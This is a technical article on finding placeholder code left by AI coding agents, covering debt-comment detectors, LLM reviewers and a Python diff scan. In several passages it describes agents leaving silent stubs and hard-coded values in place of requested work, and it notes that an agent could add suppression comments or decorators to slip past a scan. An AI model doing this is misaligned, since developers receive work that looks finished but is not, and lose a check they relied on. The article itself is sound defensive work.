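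The team selected 380 functions that contained a TODO and had a docstring, a short description of what the function does. Copilot then wrote each function again from three prompts. The first had the function's name, inputs and docstring. The second added the TODO, and the third added the same text without the word "TODO". The researchers read each new version and judged whether it still had the problem the TODO described. They did not test whether the code was otherwise correct.

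| Added to the function's name and docstring | New versions without the problem, out of 380 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82 (21.6%) |
| The TODO comment | 66 (17.4%) |
| The same text without the word "TODO" | 99 (26.1%) |

Telling Copilot about the problem made the result slightly worse if the message began with "TODO", and better if it didn't. In one case, Copilot explained its code with comments when the prompt left out the comment "TODO: Document", but wrote none when the prompt included it.

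OBrien and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Code near a comment like "TODO: check divide by zero" usually lacks the check, so a model that imitates such code leaves it out. Without the word "TODO", the comment looks like a description of code that has the check. Adding the TODO brought the problem back in 29 of the 82 functions that had been free of it, but removed the problem from 13 of the other 298. The paper's summary mistakenly gives the harmful effect as 35.36% of the 380 comments, when it is 35.36% of the 82.

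Copilot also added a new TODO while rewriting a function that selects part of a sequence alignment: "TODO - Should we copy the alphabet and gap character?" The researchers again blame the training data, since their prompt contained nothing like it. But they had Copilot work inside a copy of the original file so that it could use the surrounding code. If that file contained other TODOs, those could also have prompted the new one, and one case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

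Developers now give agents explicit instructions, sometimes as TODOs. That only works if the model treats the comment as a task, which Copilot often didn't do in the experiment, so a TODO in a file may no longer make an agent's code worse. The experiment's advice on wording is probably less dated. Copilot did well with many comments that named a concrete action, but it tended to write more code with the same problems when a comment only complained about the code, such as "this is hacky".

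Apart from imitation, agents sometimes write markers because they lack what they need to finish. An agent without a password for the exchange-rate service can't test a real request, and one that doesn't know which service the company uses can only guess. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed software professionals in Bangladesh for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*. Participants told them that faulty AI-written code often resulted from unclear requirements and missing project context. The study did not ask about placeholder comments, but the same conditions would give an agent good reason to leave one.

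### The missing count

Jahan and colleagues list 12 earlier studies of technical debt and AI, published between 2024 and 2026. Only two of them, one by Al Mujahid and Imran and one by Brahmi and colleagues, study debt comments connected with AI-written code. Both start from the comments, so neither can find a substitution that has no comment.

The share of substitutions that agents marked can't be worked out from the published count of 525 agent-written comments, because the count leaves out unmarked substitutions. Suppose that 300 of the comments each mark a different substitution. The marked share would be 75% if the agents made another 100 substitutions without a marker, but 10% if they made another 2,700.

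Counting unmarked substitutions requires an independent record of what the developer requested, which AIDev often lacks. It contains 4,923 links between pull requests and GitHub issues, the posts in which people report bugs or propose features. These links cover at most 15% of the 33,596 pull requests with code. For most of the others, researchers have to infer the request largely from the pull request's description, which the agent may have written.

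## Recognising an admission written in ordinary words

A search for tags can't find a comment like "stock is always 12 until the warehouse feed exists", although any programmer would read it as an admission. Researchers have been building programs to recognise such comments since 2014. These detectors became steadily more complex, but one team found that searching for four tags worked about as well as most of them. That result depends heavily on how people wrote the test comments, and agents may write theirs differently.

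### From phrase lists to neural networks

A search using Potdar and Shihab's 62 patterns counts a comment as debt if it contains any of them. Some patterns are single words, such as "kludge" and "yuck", and others are whole remarks, such as "hang our heads in shame". *Identifying self-admitted technical debt in open source projects using text mining* (Huang, Shihab and colleagues, 2017) tested the list on eight open-source Java projects. Precision averaged 0.770 and recall 0.069, so most hits were real but the search missed about 93% of the debt.

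Researchers usually combine the two numbers into one, called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low whenever either number is low. The phrase list averaged 0.123 across the eight projects.

Much of this is because the list has "fixme" and "hack" but not "todo". Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *MAT*, read a sample of 277 debt comments from ten Java projects and found TODO in 187 of them (68%). Fixed phrases also miss small changes in wording. The pattern "remove this code" doesn't match a comment that starts "todo remove this old implementation", which means nearly the same thing.

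A program can learn the vocabulary of debt from comments that people have already labelled. Maldonado and Shihab built such a collection from ten Java projects with 259,229 comments. They filtered out kinds of comment that rarely admit debt, then read and labelled the rest. A second person labelled a sample, and the two agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Later teams have tested their detectors on versions of this collection.

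Maldonado, Shihab and Tsantalis (2017), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Automatically Detect Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, used it to train a maximum entropy classifier, which learns a weight for each word, adds up the weights of the words in a new comment, and converts the total into a probability. The words that best indicated requirement debt were about finishing something partly implemented. The classifier reached 90% of its best performance when trained on only 23% of the comments.

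The team scored design debt and requirement debt separately, so others had to rebuild the classifier to get one overall score. Huang and colleagues' version had a precision of 0.547, a recall of 0.623 and an F1 of 0.576 on eight projects. Guo and colleagues' version reached an F1 of 0.654 on ten projects. The data differed slightly, but such a wide gap between two versions of the same classifier is a reason not to take small differences between detectors seriously.

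Huang and colleagues' own detector also works with individual words. In one of their examples, "TODO: should have an image of a wizard or some logo", the program removes the punctuation, converts capitals to lowercase and reduces each word to its stem. It keeps "should" and "have", which text-mining programs normally discard as too common, because "should have" often means that something is missing. For each project, it selects the 10% of words that best distinguish debt comments from others and trains a naive Bayes classifier on them, which estimates how typical each word is of debt comments and multiplies the estimates together. The classifiers from the other seven projects then vote on each comment from a new project.

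This raised the average F1 to 0.737, with a precision of 0.756 and a recall of 0.733. The word selection and voting mainly improved precision. A single naive Bayes classifier, trained on all seven projects at once with every word included, found nearly as much debt but had a precision of only 0.354.

Counting words ignores their order, which can matter. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network-based Detection of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, give the example of "implement", which signals debt in "implement the recursion for" but not in a sentence about adding a method named `implement`. Their neural network represents each word as 300 numbers, chosen so that words with similar uses get similar numbers, then slides filters along the comment, each covering one to six words at a time. During training, each filter learns to respond to a certain kind of phrase, and the network classifies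 the comment using the strongest response from each filter. Because debt comments are rare, training penalises mistakes on them more heavily.

The network averaged a precision of 0.788, a recall of 0.762 and an F1 of 0.766 when trained on nine projects and tested on the tenth. Ren and colleagues could also trace a classification back to the phrases that produced it. Someone who never runs the network can still add those phrases to a search list.

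### Why four tags do so well

Guo and colleagues then tried a much simpler program that needs no training. It splits a comment into words and flags the comment if any word begins or ends with TODO, FIXME, HACK or XXX, in upper or lower case. Matching the beginning or end of a word catches typing slips such as "pleasefixme".

The table gives averages over the same ten projects. The neural network's scores in the middle columns come from Ren and colleagues, and the rest come from Guo and colleagues. The last column gives the averages when a detector is trained on only one other project instead of nine.

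| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, one training project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potdar and Shihab's patterns | 0.729 | 0.070 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Maximum entropy classifier | 0.682 | 0.637 | 0.654 | 0.556 |
| Text mining with voting | 0.761 | 0.655 | 0.696 | 0.488 |
| Neural network | 0.788 | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.563 |
| Four tags | 0.888 | 0.650 | 0.722 | 0.722 |

The tag search has the highest precision of the five methods. Only the neural network has a higher F1, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the network does much worse than the tag search when training data is scarce.

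In the sample of comments that Guo and colleagues read, 219 of the 277 debt comments (79%) contained one of the four tags, compared with 38 of the 3,420 other comments (1.1%). Any detector tested on these projects can therefore score well by learning to spot tags, and the trained detectors seem to have mostly done this. The tag search found 2,150 of the 2,812 debt comments in the full collection. Of the 662 it missed, the maximum entropy classifier found 172 (26%) and the text-mining classifier found 135 (20%). All three methods missed 434.

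These figures are more discouraging than the recalls of about 0.65 in the table, and they matter more to anyone trying to find admissions in plain English. The trained classifiers also missed some easy cases. By the same counts, the maximum entropy classifier missed 266 of the debt comments that the tag search found, and the text-mining classifier missed 225. *How Far Have We Progressed in Identifying Self-admitted Technical Debts?* (2021), the journal version of the work, points out that combining a trained classifier with a tag search easily corrects such mistakes.

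Maldonado and Shihab's filtering also makes searching for tags look more effective. They removed Javadoc comments, the formal descriptions above Java classes and methods, unless the comment contained a tag. If a description says in plain words that the method ignores discounts, it is left out of the test, so detectors aren't penalised for missing it. They also removed the comments that code editors automatically insert into new, empty methods. This is sensible for ordinary debt research, since nobody chose to write those comments. But they often sit in method bodies that nobody has filled in, so the collection leaves out some of the closest human equivalents of an agent's placeholder.

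Tag searches also produce some false positives. One of the ten projects, ArgoUML, is a diagram editor with a to-do list, and its comments include "Copy the todo items after the model". Searching for words that start with "hack" flags "hackathon". In Spanish, "todo" means "all" and "método" means "method", so a team that comments in Spanish should search only for "TODO" in capitals. Searching for "todo" anywhere in a word matches "Mastodon", the social network.

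### Whether the result carries over to agents

Recall averaged 0.650 but varied widely between projects. The tag search found 93% of the debt comments in ArgoUML but only 21% in JEdit, a text editor. JEdit's developers preferred remarks such as "Nasty hardcoded values", and only 40 of their 195 debt comments contained one of the four tags. The neural network did better on JEdit, with a recall of 0.489, but still missed about half of the debt comments. The journal version therefore recommends the tag search as a baseline for projects whose comments use many tags.

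An agent that writes "In a real implementation this would call an API" is more like JEdit's developers. The sentence contains none of the four tags and none of Potdar and Shihab's patterns. Of the 15 typical wordings in the table of telltale phrases, only "quick hack" would match either search. This test is a little unfair, because toolmakers collect these phrases to catch what a tag search misses. Still, it shows that a scan that scores very well on Java projects could miss almost all of an agent's admissions.

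How much it would find depends on how often agents use tags when they admit something. Al Mujahid and Imran's data can't show this, because they kept only comments that contained a tag. Their hits made up 1.47% of the AI-related comments, which they note is close to the 1.86% that earlier researchers found in the Java projects. But the Java figure includes admissions in any wording, so the two rates are comparable only if few developers left out the tag. Counting the tags in Brahmi and colleagues' 525 agent-written comments would be a better test.

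If a team instructs its agents to begin every note about unfinished work with TODO, and they comply, a search for that word will find more of the notes, as it does in ArgoUML compared with JEdit. If a project already uses other markers, the search can include them. EMF, a modelling framework, uses TBD and REVISIT. When Guo and colleagues added those two words, recall on EMF rose from 0.351 to 0.595, while precision fell from 1.000 to 0.898. For JEdit they added "Note", which more than doubled recall to 0.441 but cut precision from 0.851 to 0.683, since people also use "note" for ordinary explanations.

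### Language models as readers

A large language model can classify a comment without any labelled examples. A script sends it the comment, along with a question about whether the author is saying that something is missing. A current model will easily recognise "stock is always 12 until the warehouse feed exists" as such an admission, even though the comment contains no tag or standard phrase.

None of the detectors in the table above is a large language model, so their scores don't show how much one would improve detection. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt Detection Approaches* (2023), a review of the field, cites a comparison of ChatGPT with small deep-learning models on this task, titled in part "Why not together?" According to *Leveraging Context Information for Self Admitted Technical Debt Detection* (2025), existing approaches still raise many false alarms, flagging comments that contain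 no admission.

Even a very high score on the ten Java projects would be weak evidence that a language model can recognise admissions written in ordinary words. Most of the debt comments in those projects have tags, and Huang and colleagues put their labelled data on GitHub, so a model may have seen the labels in training. A better test would use recent comments by agents and score tagged and untagged admissions separately.

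The bigger advantage of a language model is that it can read the code along with the comment. "Use the cached price for now" might sit above a finished function that refreshes its cache every minute, or above a line that returns 9.99. Only the code shows whether anything is missing. A good prompt therefore includes the whole function and asks both whether the comment indicates missing work and whether the code actually lacks it. If the comment indicates missing work but the code is complete, the comment is probably out of date.

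Plothole, the tool described in *Finding Plotholes in AI-Assisted Code*, sends each file to Mistral's coding model Devstral, which runs on the author's own graphics card. In the 98-file project, it reported 11 findings in eight files and rated one as high severity and ten as medium.

Some of the medium findings look useful. Two functions that should have returned a logger with extra details attached had placeholder comments, and according to Plothole they returned the original logger unchanged. A program that calls them would keep running, but its logs would lack the details. Four of the other findings were in test files, where stand-ins are normal. Two of those four were about `NotImplementedError`, a Python error, even though the files are in Go. The name may have appeared in some test data, or the model may have made it up.

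The high-severity finding was worse. Plothole reported an "explicit TODO/FIXME comment" but quoted "Get dashboard data", which contains neither tag. The author gave the findings to Claude Code, which had written the code, and it classed this comment as a description of working code. The only finding in the author's other project, the login check with the out-of-date comment, was also rated high and also seems to have been a false alarm. It stopped the build, because Plothole was set to fail that project's build on any finding. The author plans to test the tool systematically but hadn't done so when writing, so nobody knows how many placeholders it missed.

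Unlike a text search, a language model may flag a comment in one run and pass it in the next, because it chooses its words partly at random. Its answers can also change when the provider updates it. Using a fixed model version and reducing the randomness both help. Plothole also stores its results and reuses them for files it has already checked, which saves time and keeps the results consistent, including any wrong ones.

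Having a model read the code usually costs little. If the 98 files averaged 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) and a model cost $3 per million input tokens, reading them all would cost about 59 cents. Reading five such files changed in a pull request would cost 3 cents, plus a little for the model's replies. Running a model locally, as Plothole does, avoids the fee but requires hardware and time.

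The staff time spent reading false alarms tends to cost more than running the model. Suppose a team's agents write 1,000 comments in a month, and 20 of them are admissions that work is missing. A model that finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 3% of the rest will raise 29 false alarms, so only 38% of its flags will be right. The tag search wrongly flagged about 1% of the ordinary comments in the Java collection.

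### Ten comments, three methods

The ten invented comments below show where the methods differ. The tag search follows Guo and colleagues' rule. The phrase search matches "real implementation", "for demonstration", "mock data", "placeholder" and "for now". The last column shows the answer a careful model should give after reading the comment and the function. A real model will sometimes get it wrong.

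| Comment | What the code does | Tags | Phrases | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "TODO: fetch the current rate" | Multiplies by 1.08 | Flag | Pass | Work missing |
| "In a real implementation this would ask the warehouse" | Returns 12 | Pass | Flag | Work missing |
| "Stock is always 12 until the warehouse feed exists" | Returns 12 | Pass | Pass | Work missing |
| "TO DO: email the receipt" | Nothing | Pass | Pass | Work missing |
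| "Sort the user's todo items by date" | Sorts them | Flag | Pass | Finished |
| "FIXME: slow for very large orders" | Works, slowly | Flag | Pass | Finished, could be faster |
| "Keep the old date format for now so older apps work" | Formats dates correctly | Pass | Flag | Finished |
| "Grey placeholder text in the search box" | Shows the text | Pass | Flag | Finished |
| "Refunds go to the manual queue" | Adds the order to a list for staff | Pass | Pass | Depends on the request |
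| "Check the card with the bank" | Returns `True` | Pass | Pass | Work missing, not admitted |

The examples are deliberately difficult, so the number each method gets right doesn't measure its accuracy. The tag search misses "TO DO" written with a space, a real weakness that Guo and colleagues found in two of the Java projects. Adding the spaced form to the list fixes it. The comment about stock is harder to catch, because no sensible phrase list would include its wording.

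The last two comments don't give a model enough information to judge the code. The refund code is a substitution only if the shop asked for automatic refunds, so the model also needs the original request in its prompt. The comment about the bank admits nothing, so a model that reads only comments would pass it. A model that also reads the code can notice that no check takes place, but that is code review rather than a search for markers.

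### Choosing a method

Searching for tags is enough when nearly all of a project's admissions contain one. To find out, someone can read a few hundred comments from recent agent changes and count the admissions without a tag. If there are hardly any, a longer list of search terms will mostly add false alarms. A tag search also suits a first check that has to be fast and give the same result every time.

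A phrase list is worth adding when untagged admissions keep using the same few wordings, as agents' comments about "a real implementation" do. The same sample shows which phrases mostly match real admissions and so belong on the list. A match on "for now" may be better treated as a note to the reviewer than as a reason to block the change.

A model is worth using when the wording varies too much for a list, or when a silent stub would do serious harm, as in code that handles payments or logins. Guo and colleagues' experiments suggest running the tag search first and giving the model only the comments that the search doesn't flag. When they combined tags with the text-mining classifier in this way, recall rose from 0.650 for tags alone to 0.724, though precision fell somewhat.

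A team with too many false alarms can instead have the model check only the hits from the tag and phrase searches. This is cheaper because the model reads far fewer comments, but it can't find admissions that the searches missed and may discard real ones. Guo and colleagues compared the errors of two older classifiers with those of the tag search, and each classifier missed more than a tenth of the debt comments that the tag search had found. Having the model sort the hits by importance is therefore safer than letting it delete them.

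## Writing the scan for a proposed change

A scan of a proposed change looks only at what the change adds or edits. It finds those lines, extracts their comments, searches the comments for tags and telltale phrases, and checks the edited functions for stub bodies. It then drops hits with a known innocent explanation and reports the rest. For Python, the main steps take about 50 lines of code.

### A change with six places to check

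Suppose a developer asks an agent to extend a to-do app. The app should sort tasks by deadline, save them to a calendar file, work out the user's free hours from a calendar, and estimate the travel time between two places. The developer also wants a base class for reminders, so that colleagues can write the email and text-message versions. The agent adds a new file, `tasks.py`:

```diff
@@ -0,0 +1,24 @@
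+from abc import ABC, abstractmethod
+
+def sort_tasks(tasks):
+    # TODO: sort by deadline
+    return tasks
+
+class CalendarExport:
+    def save(self, tasks):
+        raise NotImplementedError
+
+class Reminder(ABC):
+    @abstractmethod
+    def send(self, task):
+        pass
+
+def free_hours(user):
+    # In a real implementation this would read the calendar
+    return 6
+
+def new_task(text):
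+    return {"text": text, "status": "TODO"}
+
+def travel_minutes(start, end):
+    return 20
```

Four of the six functions are substitutions. `sort_tasks` returns the tasks unsorted, `save` raises an error, `free_hours` gives everyone six free hours, and the fourth sets every journey to 20 minutes. The other two are fine. `send` is empty because the colleagues' versions will replace it, and `new_task` correctly sets a new task's status to "TODO".

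The quickest scan is a plain text search:

```
grep -nE "TODO|NotImplementedError|pass$|real implementation" tasks.py
```

The scan returns five lines, three of which belong to substitutions, so its precision is 3/5. It finds three of the four substitutions, counting both marked and unmarked ones, so its recall is 3/4. The two false alarms, `send` and `new_task`, are easy to dismiss here, but a to-do app may have the word "TODO" in dozens of files.

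### Finding the added lines

Git can list what a branch has changed since it split from the main one:

```
git diff -U0 origin/main...HEAD
```

The `-U0` option leaves out the unchanged lines that Git normally prints around each change. Each block of changes starts with a header such as `@@ -40,2 +41,5 @@`, which means two lines starting at line 40 of the old file have become five lines starting at line 41 of the new one. The scan stores the line numbers 41 to 45 and ignores hits on other lines.

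This keeps old markers out of the report. ESLint's documentation for *no-warning-comments*, a rule that reports TODOs in JavaScript, warns that a large code base without a policy on such comments may produce hundreds of warnings. Developers then get used to them and overlook other warnings.

The scan should store line numbers but read the whole new file, because a few lines cut out of a program are often not valid code. A line from the middle of a long string, for example, has no quotation marks to show that it is text. The next step uses a Python module whose behaviour on invalid code is undefined, according to its documentation, Drake's *tokenize*.

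A change can also empty a function without adding a line. If an agent deletes everything below a function's docstring, Python still accepts the function, which now returns `None`. Git's header for such a deletion, for example `@@ -12,6 +11,0 @@`, gives the number of the line just before the gap. Adding that number to the stored set makes the scan check the function too.

### Separating comments from strings

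A tokenizer splits source code into its smallest meaningful pieces, such as names, numbers, strings and comments. Python's own tokenizer labels each piece with its type and position, so the scan can search comments and nothing else:

```python
import io, re, tokenize

TAG = re.compile(r"^#+\s*(?i:todo|fixme|hack|xxx)\b"
                 r"|\b(?:TO ?DO|FIXME|HACK|XXX)\b")
PHRASE = re.compile(r"(?i)\b(?:real implementation"
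                    r"|for demonstration|mock data)\b")

def scan_comments(source, edited):
    reader = io.StringIO(source).readline
    for token in tokenize.generate_tokens(reader):
        line = token.start[0]
        if token.type == tokenize.COMMENT and line in edited:
            if TAG.search(token.string):
                yield line, "tag"
            elif PHRASE.search(token.string):
                yield line, "phrase"
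```

Here `edited` is the set of line numbers from the diff. On `tasks.py`, the function reports the comments on lines 4 and 17. It skips the "TODO" on line 21 because the tokenizer labels it as a string.

The tag pattern matches upper-case tags anywhere in a comment but lower-case tags only at the start, so it catches "todo: email the receipt" and ignores "Sort the user's todo items by date". It also catches "TO DO" with a space. The three phrases are a sample, and a team should add the wordings its own agents use.

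The scan can miss a phrase that is split across comment lines. If an agent writes "In a real" on one line and "implementation" on the next, Python's tokenizer returns two comments and neither matches. Joining comments on consecutive lines before the search solves this.

Whether to search docstrings is a harder choice. Text such as "Placeholder that always returns six hours" marks unfinished code as clearly in a docstring as in a comment, but the tokenizer treats a docstring as a string. Searching docstrings finds such text, along with ordinary documentation that uses the same words. Version 4.0 of Pylint, a linter (static-analysis tool) for Python, added an option that extends its TODO search to docstrings (Pylint, 2025).

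### Finding stub bodies

The comment search can't find `save` or any other stub without a comment. A text search for `pass` also matches `pass` in error handlers and loops, so the scan has to check whether a function contains only `pass`.

A syntax tree provides this. It represents a program by its structure, so that each function is an object with a list of the statements in its body. Python builds the tree with one call:

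```python
import ast

def does_nothing(statement):
    return isinstance(statement, ast.Pass) or (
        isinstance(statement, ast.Expr)
        and isinstance(statement.value, ast.Constant))

def stub_rule(function):
    body = [s for s in function.body if not does_nothing(s)]
    if not body:
        return "empty-body"
    if len(body) == 1 and isinstance(body[0], ast.Raise):
        if "NotImplementedError" in ast.unparse(body[0]):
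            return "loud-stub"

def scan_functions(source, edited):
    tree = ast.parse(source)
    exempt = set(exempt_methods(tree))
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if (isinstance(node, (ast.FunctionDef, ast.AsyncFunctionDef))
                and node not in exempt):
            rule = stub_rule(node)
            lines = range(node.lineno, node.end_lineno + 1)
            if rule and not edited.isdisjoint(lines):
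                yield node.lineno, rule
```

`does_nothing` matches `pass`, a bare `...` and a docstring. `stub_rule` removes those statements and checks what remains. If nothing remains, the function has an empty body. If the only remaining statement raises `NotImplementedError`, the function is a loud stub. This version misses a function that checks its input before raising the error, because two statements remain.

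Older examples online often test for an ellipsis with `ast.Ellipsis`. Python's *ast* lists that class as deprecated since version 3.8 and due for removal, so new code should test for `ast.Constant` as above.

If the file contains a syntax error, `ast.parse` fails. The scan should report the error as a finding, because a truncated file is one of the things it is meant to catch. If the scan skipped the file, a broken edit would look the same as one with no problems.

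### Exempting abstract methods and interfaces

The code above still needs a function that recognises methods whose bodies are meant to be empty:

```python
def exempt_methods(tree):
    for cls in ast.walk(tree):
        if isinstance(cls, ast.ClassDef):
            bases = " ".join(map(ast.unparse, cls.bases))
            for item in cls.body:
                marks = " ".join(map(ast.unparse,
                                getattr(item, "decorator_list", [])))
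                if "Protocol" in bases or (
                        "ABC" in bases and "abstractmethod" in marks):
                    yield item
```

A class based on `Protocol` describes which methods other classes must have, so the function exempts all methods in that class. In a class based on `ABC` (abstract base class), the function exempts only methods with the `@abstractmethod` decorator, such as `send`.

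The scan checks for `ABC` as well as `@abstractmethod` because the decorator doesn't prevent a program from creating objects from an ordinary class. In an `ABC` class that still has abstract methods, Python raises an error when a program tries to create an object, so a program can't use `Reminder` until someone writes a `send` for it. If the scan checked only for `@abstractmethod`, an agent could add that line above the unfinished `save` and pass the scan, but the program would still create a `CalendarExport` and crash when it saved. The `ABC` check gives a false alarm when a class inherits from `ABC` indirectly, through another class.

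Base classes without the `@abstractmethod` decorator are the difficult case, because Python's documentation doesn't require it for an abstract method to raise `NotImplementedError`. Real Python, a tutorial site, illustrates the error with a class `Animal` whose `speak` method raises it. In a syntax tree, `Animal.speak` and `CalendarExport.save` have the same shape. The scan can search the repository for a subclass of `Animal` that defines its own `speak`, which would be good evidence that the method is abstract. If there isn't one, that is weaker evidence of a stub, because a library's users may write the subclasses in their own projects.

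A few other Python constructs need exemptions. Constructors often contain only `pass`. The `@overload` decorator marks extra signatures of a function for type checkers, and the bodies under those signatures never run. Files ending in `.pyi` contain only type information, so nearly every body in them is `...`.

The empty-body rule is worth keeping for functions whose names start with `test_`, even though many teams exclude test files from the scan. An empty test always passes, so if an agent writes `def test_refund(): pass`, the results show one more passing test even though nobody has tested refunds.

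Some teams accept a TODO if it includes a ticket reference. Pylint's *fixme_docstring.rc*, a settings file from Pylint's own tests, does this for FIXME with the pattern `FIXME(?!.*ISSUE-\d+)`, which matches the tag unless "ISSUE-" and a number follow it. The file also leaves plain FIXME out of the ordinary list of tags, because that list would match even the comments with a ticket. A careful scan also checks that the ticket exists in the issue tracker.

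### Reporting the hits

A useful report gives the file, the line, the rule and a severity. For `tasks.py`, it could look like this:

```
tasks.py:4   warning  tag        TODO: sort by deadline
tasks.py:8   warning  loud-stub  save() only raises NotImplementedError
tasks.py:17  error    phrase     In a real implementation this would...
```

All three hits are substitutions, so precision has risen from 3/5 to 3/3. Recall is still 3/4 because the fourth substitution, `travel_minutes`, has no marker, so better parsing doesn't help the scan find it.

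This function returns a constant and uses neither `start` nor `end`, which is odd for a function that should compare two places. A stricter rule could flag that pattern. It would also catch `free_hours`, but it would miss a currency converter that returns `amount * 1.08`, because the converter uses its argument. It would also flag some finished code, such as a plug-in that deliberately answers "yes" to every request. The rule looks for suspicious code rather than admissions that code is unfinished, so its hits are best reported separately.

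The scan reports an error for `free_hours` because its comment is strong evidence and the function returns a plausible number. It reports only a warning for `save` because that function fails visibly. Whether an error should also stop the merge is a separate decision.

The scan also has to distinguish a clean result from a failure to run. NoEllipsis exits with 0 when it finds nothing serious enough to fail the check, 1 when it does, and 2 when something goes wrong, such as an unreadable file. A home-made script that catches its own errors and exits with 0 makes a failed scan look like a clean result.

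### What existing linters cover

Many projects already run a linter that can do part of this work.

| Rule | What it finds by default | Telltale phrases | Empty bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff FIX001 to FIX004 | FIXME, TODO, XXX and HACK comments | No | No |
| Ruff TD001, TD003 | TODOs with the wrong tag or no ticket link | No | No |
| Pylint `fixme` | FIXME, XXX and TODO comments | If the user adds them | No |
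| ESLint `no-warning-comments` | The same tags at the start of a comment | If the user adds them | No |
| SonarQube's TODO rule | TODO comments | No | No |
| Clippy `todo`, `unimplemented` | The two Rust macros | No | No |

On `tasks.py`, the Python rules for tags would catch the TODO in `sort_tasks` and nothing else, or one substitution out of four.

Ruff, Astral's fast Python linter, has two families of rules that are easy to confuse. The FIX rules report that a tag is present. For example, Astral's *line-contains-todo (FIX002)* recommends resolving the issue before deploying the code, and Astral's *line-contains-hack (FIX004)* covers HACK, which Pylint and ESLint leave out by default. The TD rules check how the tag is written. Astral's *invalid-todo-tag (TD001)* flags FIXME and XXX because every such comment should say TODO. If a project turns on only the TD rules, Ruff will therefore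 accept "TODO: sort by deadline" once it has the right format and a link.

Astral's *TD003 error in regex or misleading error message* (2025), a user's bug report, points out that the ticket rule, TD003, accepted a full link or a number such as #123 anywhere in the comment, but recognised a ticket name such as FOOBAR-1234 only on a separate line. It is worth testing the rule on the team's own ticket format before relying on it.

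Pylint's default tags are FIXME, XXX and TODO, according to Pylint's *Standard Checkers*, and the `notes-rgx` setting accepts further patterns, which can include telltale phrases. An older version of Pylint's source code matches the pattern directly after the `#`, so a phrase in the middle of a comment needs `.*` in front of it.

ESLint's rule is the easiest to extend, because its search terms can be several words long:

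```json
"no-warning-comments": ["error", {
  "terms": ["todo", "fixme", "xxx", "hack",
            "real implementation", "for demonstration"],
  "location": "anywhere"
}]
```

Without the `location` setting, the rule checks only the start of each comment and would miss "In a real implementation". It also requires the exact spacing, so it misses a phrase that wraps onto a new line. A word list also misses any phrase that isn't on it. The documentation's examples of code that passes include the comment "NOT READY FOR PRIME TIME", with a remark that this is not a predefined term. ESLint's source code shows that the rule is not in the recommended set, so a project has to turn it on.

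SonarQube, a code-quality server, lists TODO comments as issues by default, according to the undated post *A seamless way to keep track of technical debt*. Unless the team changes it, the estimated repair effort is the same for every TODO, whether the comment is "TODO: rename this variable" or "TODO: charge the card".

Rust's linter, Clippy, checks for the `todo!()` and `unimplemented!()` macros and doesn't read comments for these rules. Rust's *Clippy* gives `todo` as an example of an extra restriction for continuous integration, but both rules belong to a category that is off by default. A team has to name them:

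```
cargo clippy -- -D clippy::todo -D clippy::unimplemented
```

Existing rules for empty function bodies have large gaps. Semgrep's *python.lang.best-practice.pass-body.pass-body-fn* reports a Python function that contains only `pass` and suggests raising `NotImplementedError`. It ignores everything inside a class to avoid false alarms on abstract methods, so it also misses ordinary methods that nobody has implemented. Astral's *empty-method-without-abstract-decorator (B027)* covers only abstract base classes, where an empty method without an abstract decorator may be a mistake.

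DeepSource's *Function/method with an empty body* applies more widely, but any comment or docstring satisfies it, as with ESLint's rule for empty functions. An agent can therefore satisfy the rule by writing "In a real implementation this would send an email" above a `pass`. Such a rule works well only alongside a phrase search, which would catch that comment.

### Tools built for AI edits

Several small tools are meant to fill these gaps. llm-core, a plug-in for ESLint, reports comments such as "add error handling as needed" and "similar to above", and functions whose only statement throws a "not implemented" error. It allows a TODO with an issue number. Its documented patterns include "TODO: implement" but none that match "in a real implementation", so even a tool made for this job may need extra phrases.

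sloplint finds "Replace this with your actual implementation" but deliberately ignores "TODO: optimize later". It also reports decorative dividers and comments that merely repeat the code, which have nothing to do with missing work. A team that wants a check for substitutions should filter those rules out of the results.

NoEllipsis is closest to the scan described above. Its `git-diff` command examines only added lines, and its parser separates comments from strings and code. It searches only the comments for placeholder phrases, so it would not flag the "TODO" string in `new_task`. For Python, it also builds a syntax tree and exempts abstract methods, protocols, empty constructors and `.pyi` files.

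The tool's stated policy is "Prefer a miss over a false positive". It ignores placeholder text in docstrings and reports only those TODOs that look like stubs. It reports `pass` and `NotImplementedError` bodies as warnings, which don't fail the check when the user sets the threshold at errors. This policy suits a tool that runs on every change, but it makes "No issues found" weaker evidence that the code has no placeholders. Someone who wants a thorough search should at least read the warnings.

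The tool's `compare` command checks for edits that delete working code. It takes the original file and the agent's version and reports removed functions, classes and imports, as well as whether the file has shrunk by 40% or more. To get the original, a script can run `git show origin/main:converter.py` and save the output.

This would catch an agent that replaced half a file with "rest of code unchanged", even if the comment was worded unusually. It wouldn't catch the loss of two lines from the middle of a function, because the function is still there and the file is nearly as long. The size rule also flags good rewrites that make a file much shorter. The documentation acknowledges this, and users can change the percentage.

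A developer can silence NoEllipsis by adding a comment such as `# noellipsis: ignore[NE002]` to a line. This allows deliberate exceptions, but an agent can write the same comment. The scan should list every new suppression in agent-written code so a person can check the reason for it.

### Where scans go wrong

Generated files are the most common source of useless hits. Freno's scanner once searched the folders where two web tools store their finished output, and 119 of its 124 candidates came from there. Some of these files had lines as long as 162 kilobytes. The scanner copied the full lines into a request to a language model, which brought the request to 2.5 megabytes. The model returned nothing, and the program recorded the run as a success. A later step detected that the findings file was missing, but the retry sent the same oversized request and failed the same way.

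Freno's repair excluded the folders, cut each quoted line to 160 characters and treated an empty answer as a failure. The first two changes are worth copying in any scan. A diff contains generated files only if someone commits them, but many projects do commit some, such as code generated from a database schema. Those files need to be on the skip list explicitly.

When an agent splits up a large file, the diff shows moved TODOs as new lines, which can swamp the report. The scan can compare each hit with the lines removed in the same diff, ignoring leading spaces, and label exact matches as moved. Labeling them is better than dropping them, because the code below an old comment may have changed during the move. The comparison has to cover the whole change. If the script diffs one file at a time, Git can't detect that a "new" file is a renamed old one, and it counts every line in that file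 as added.

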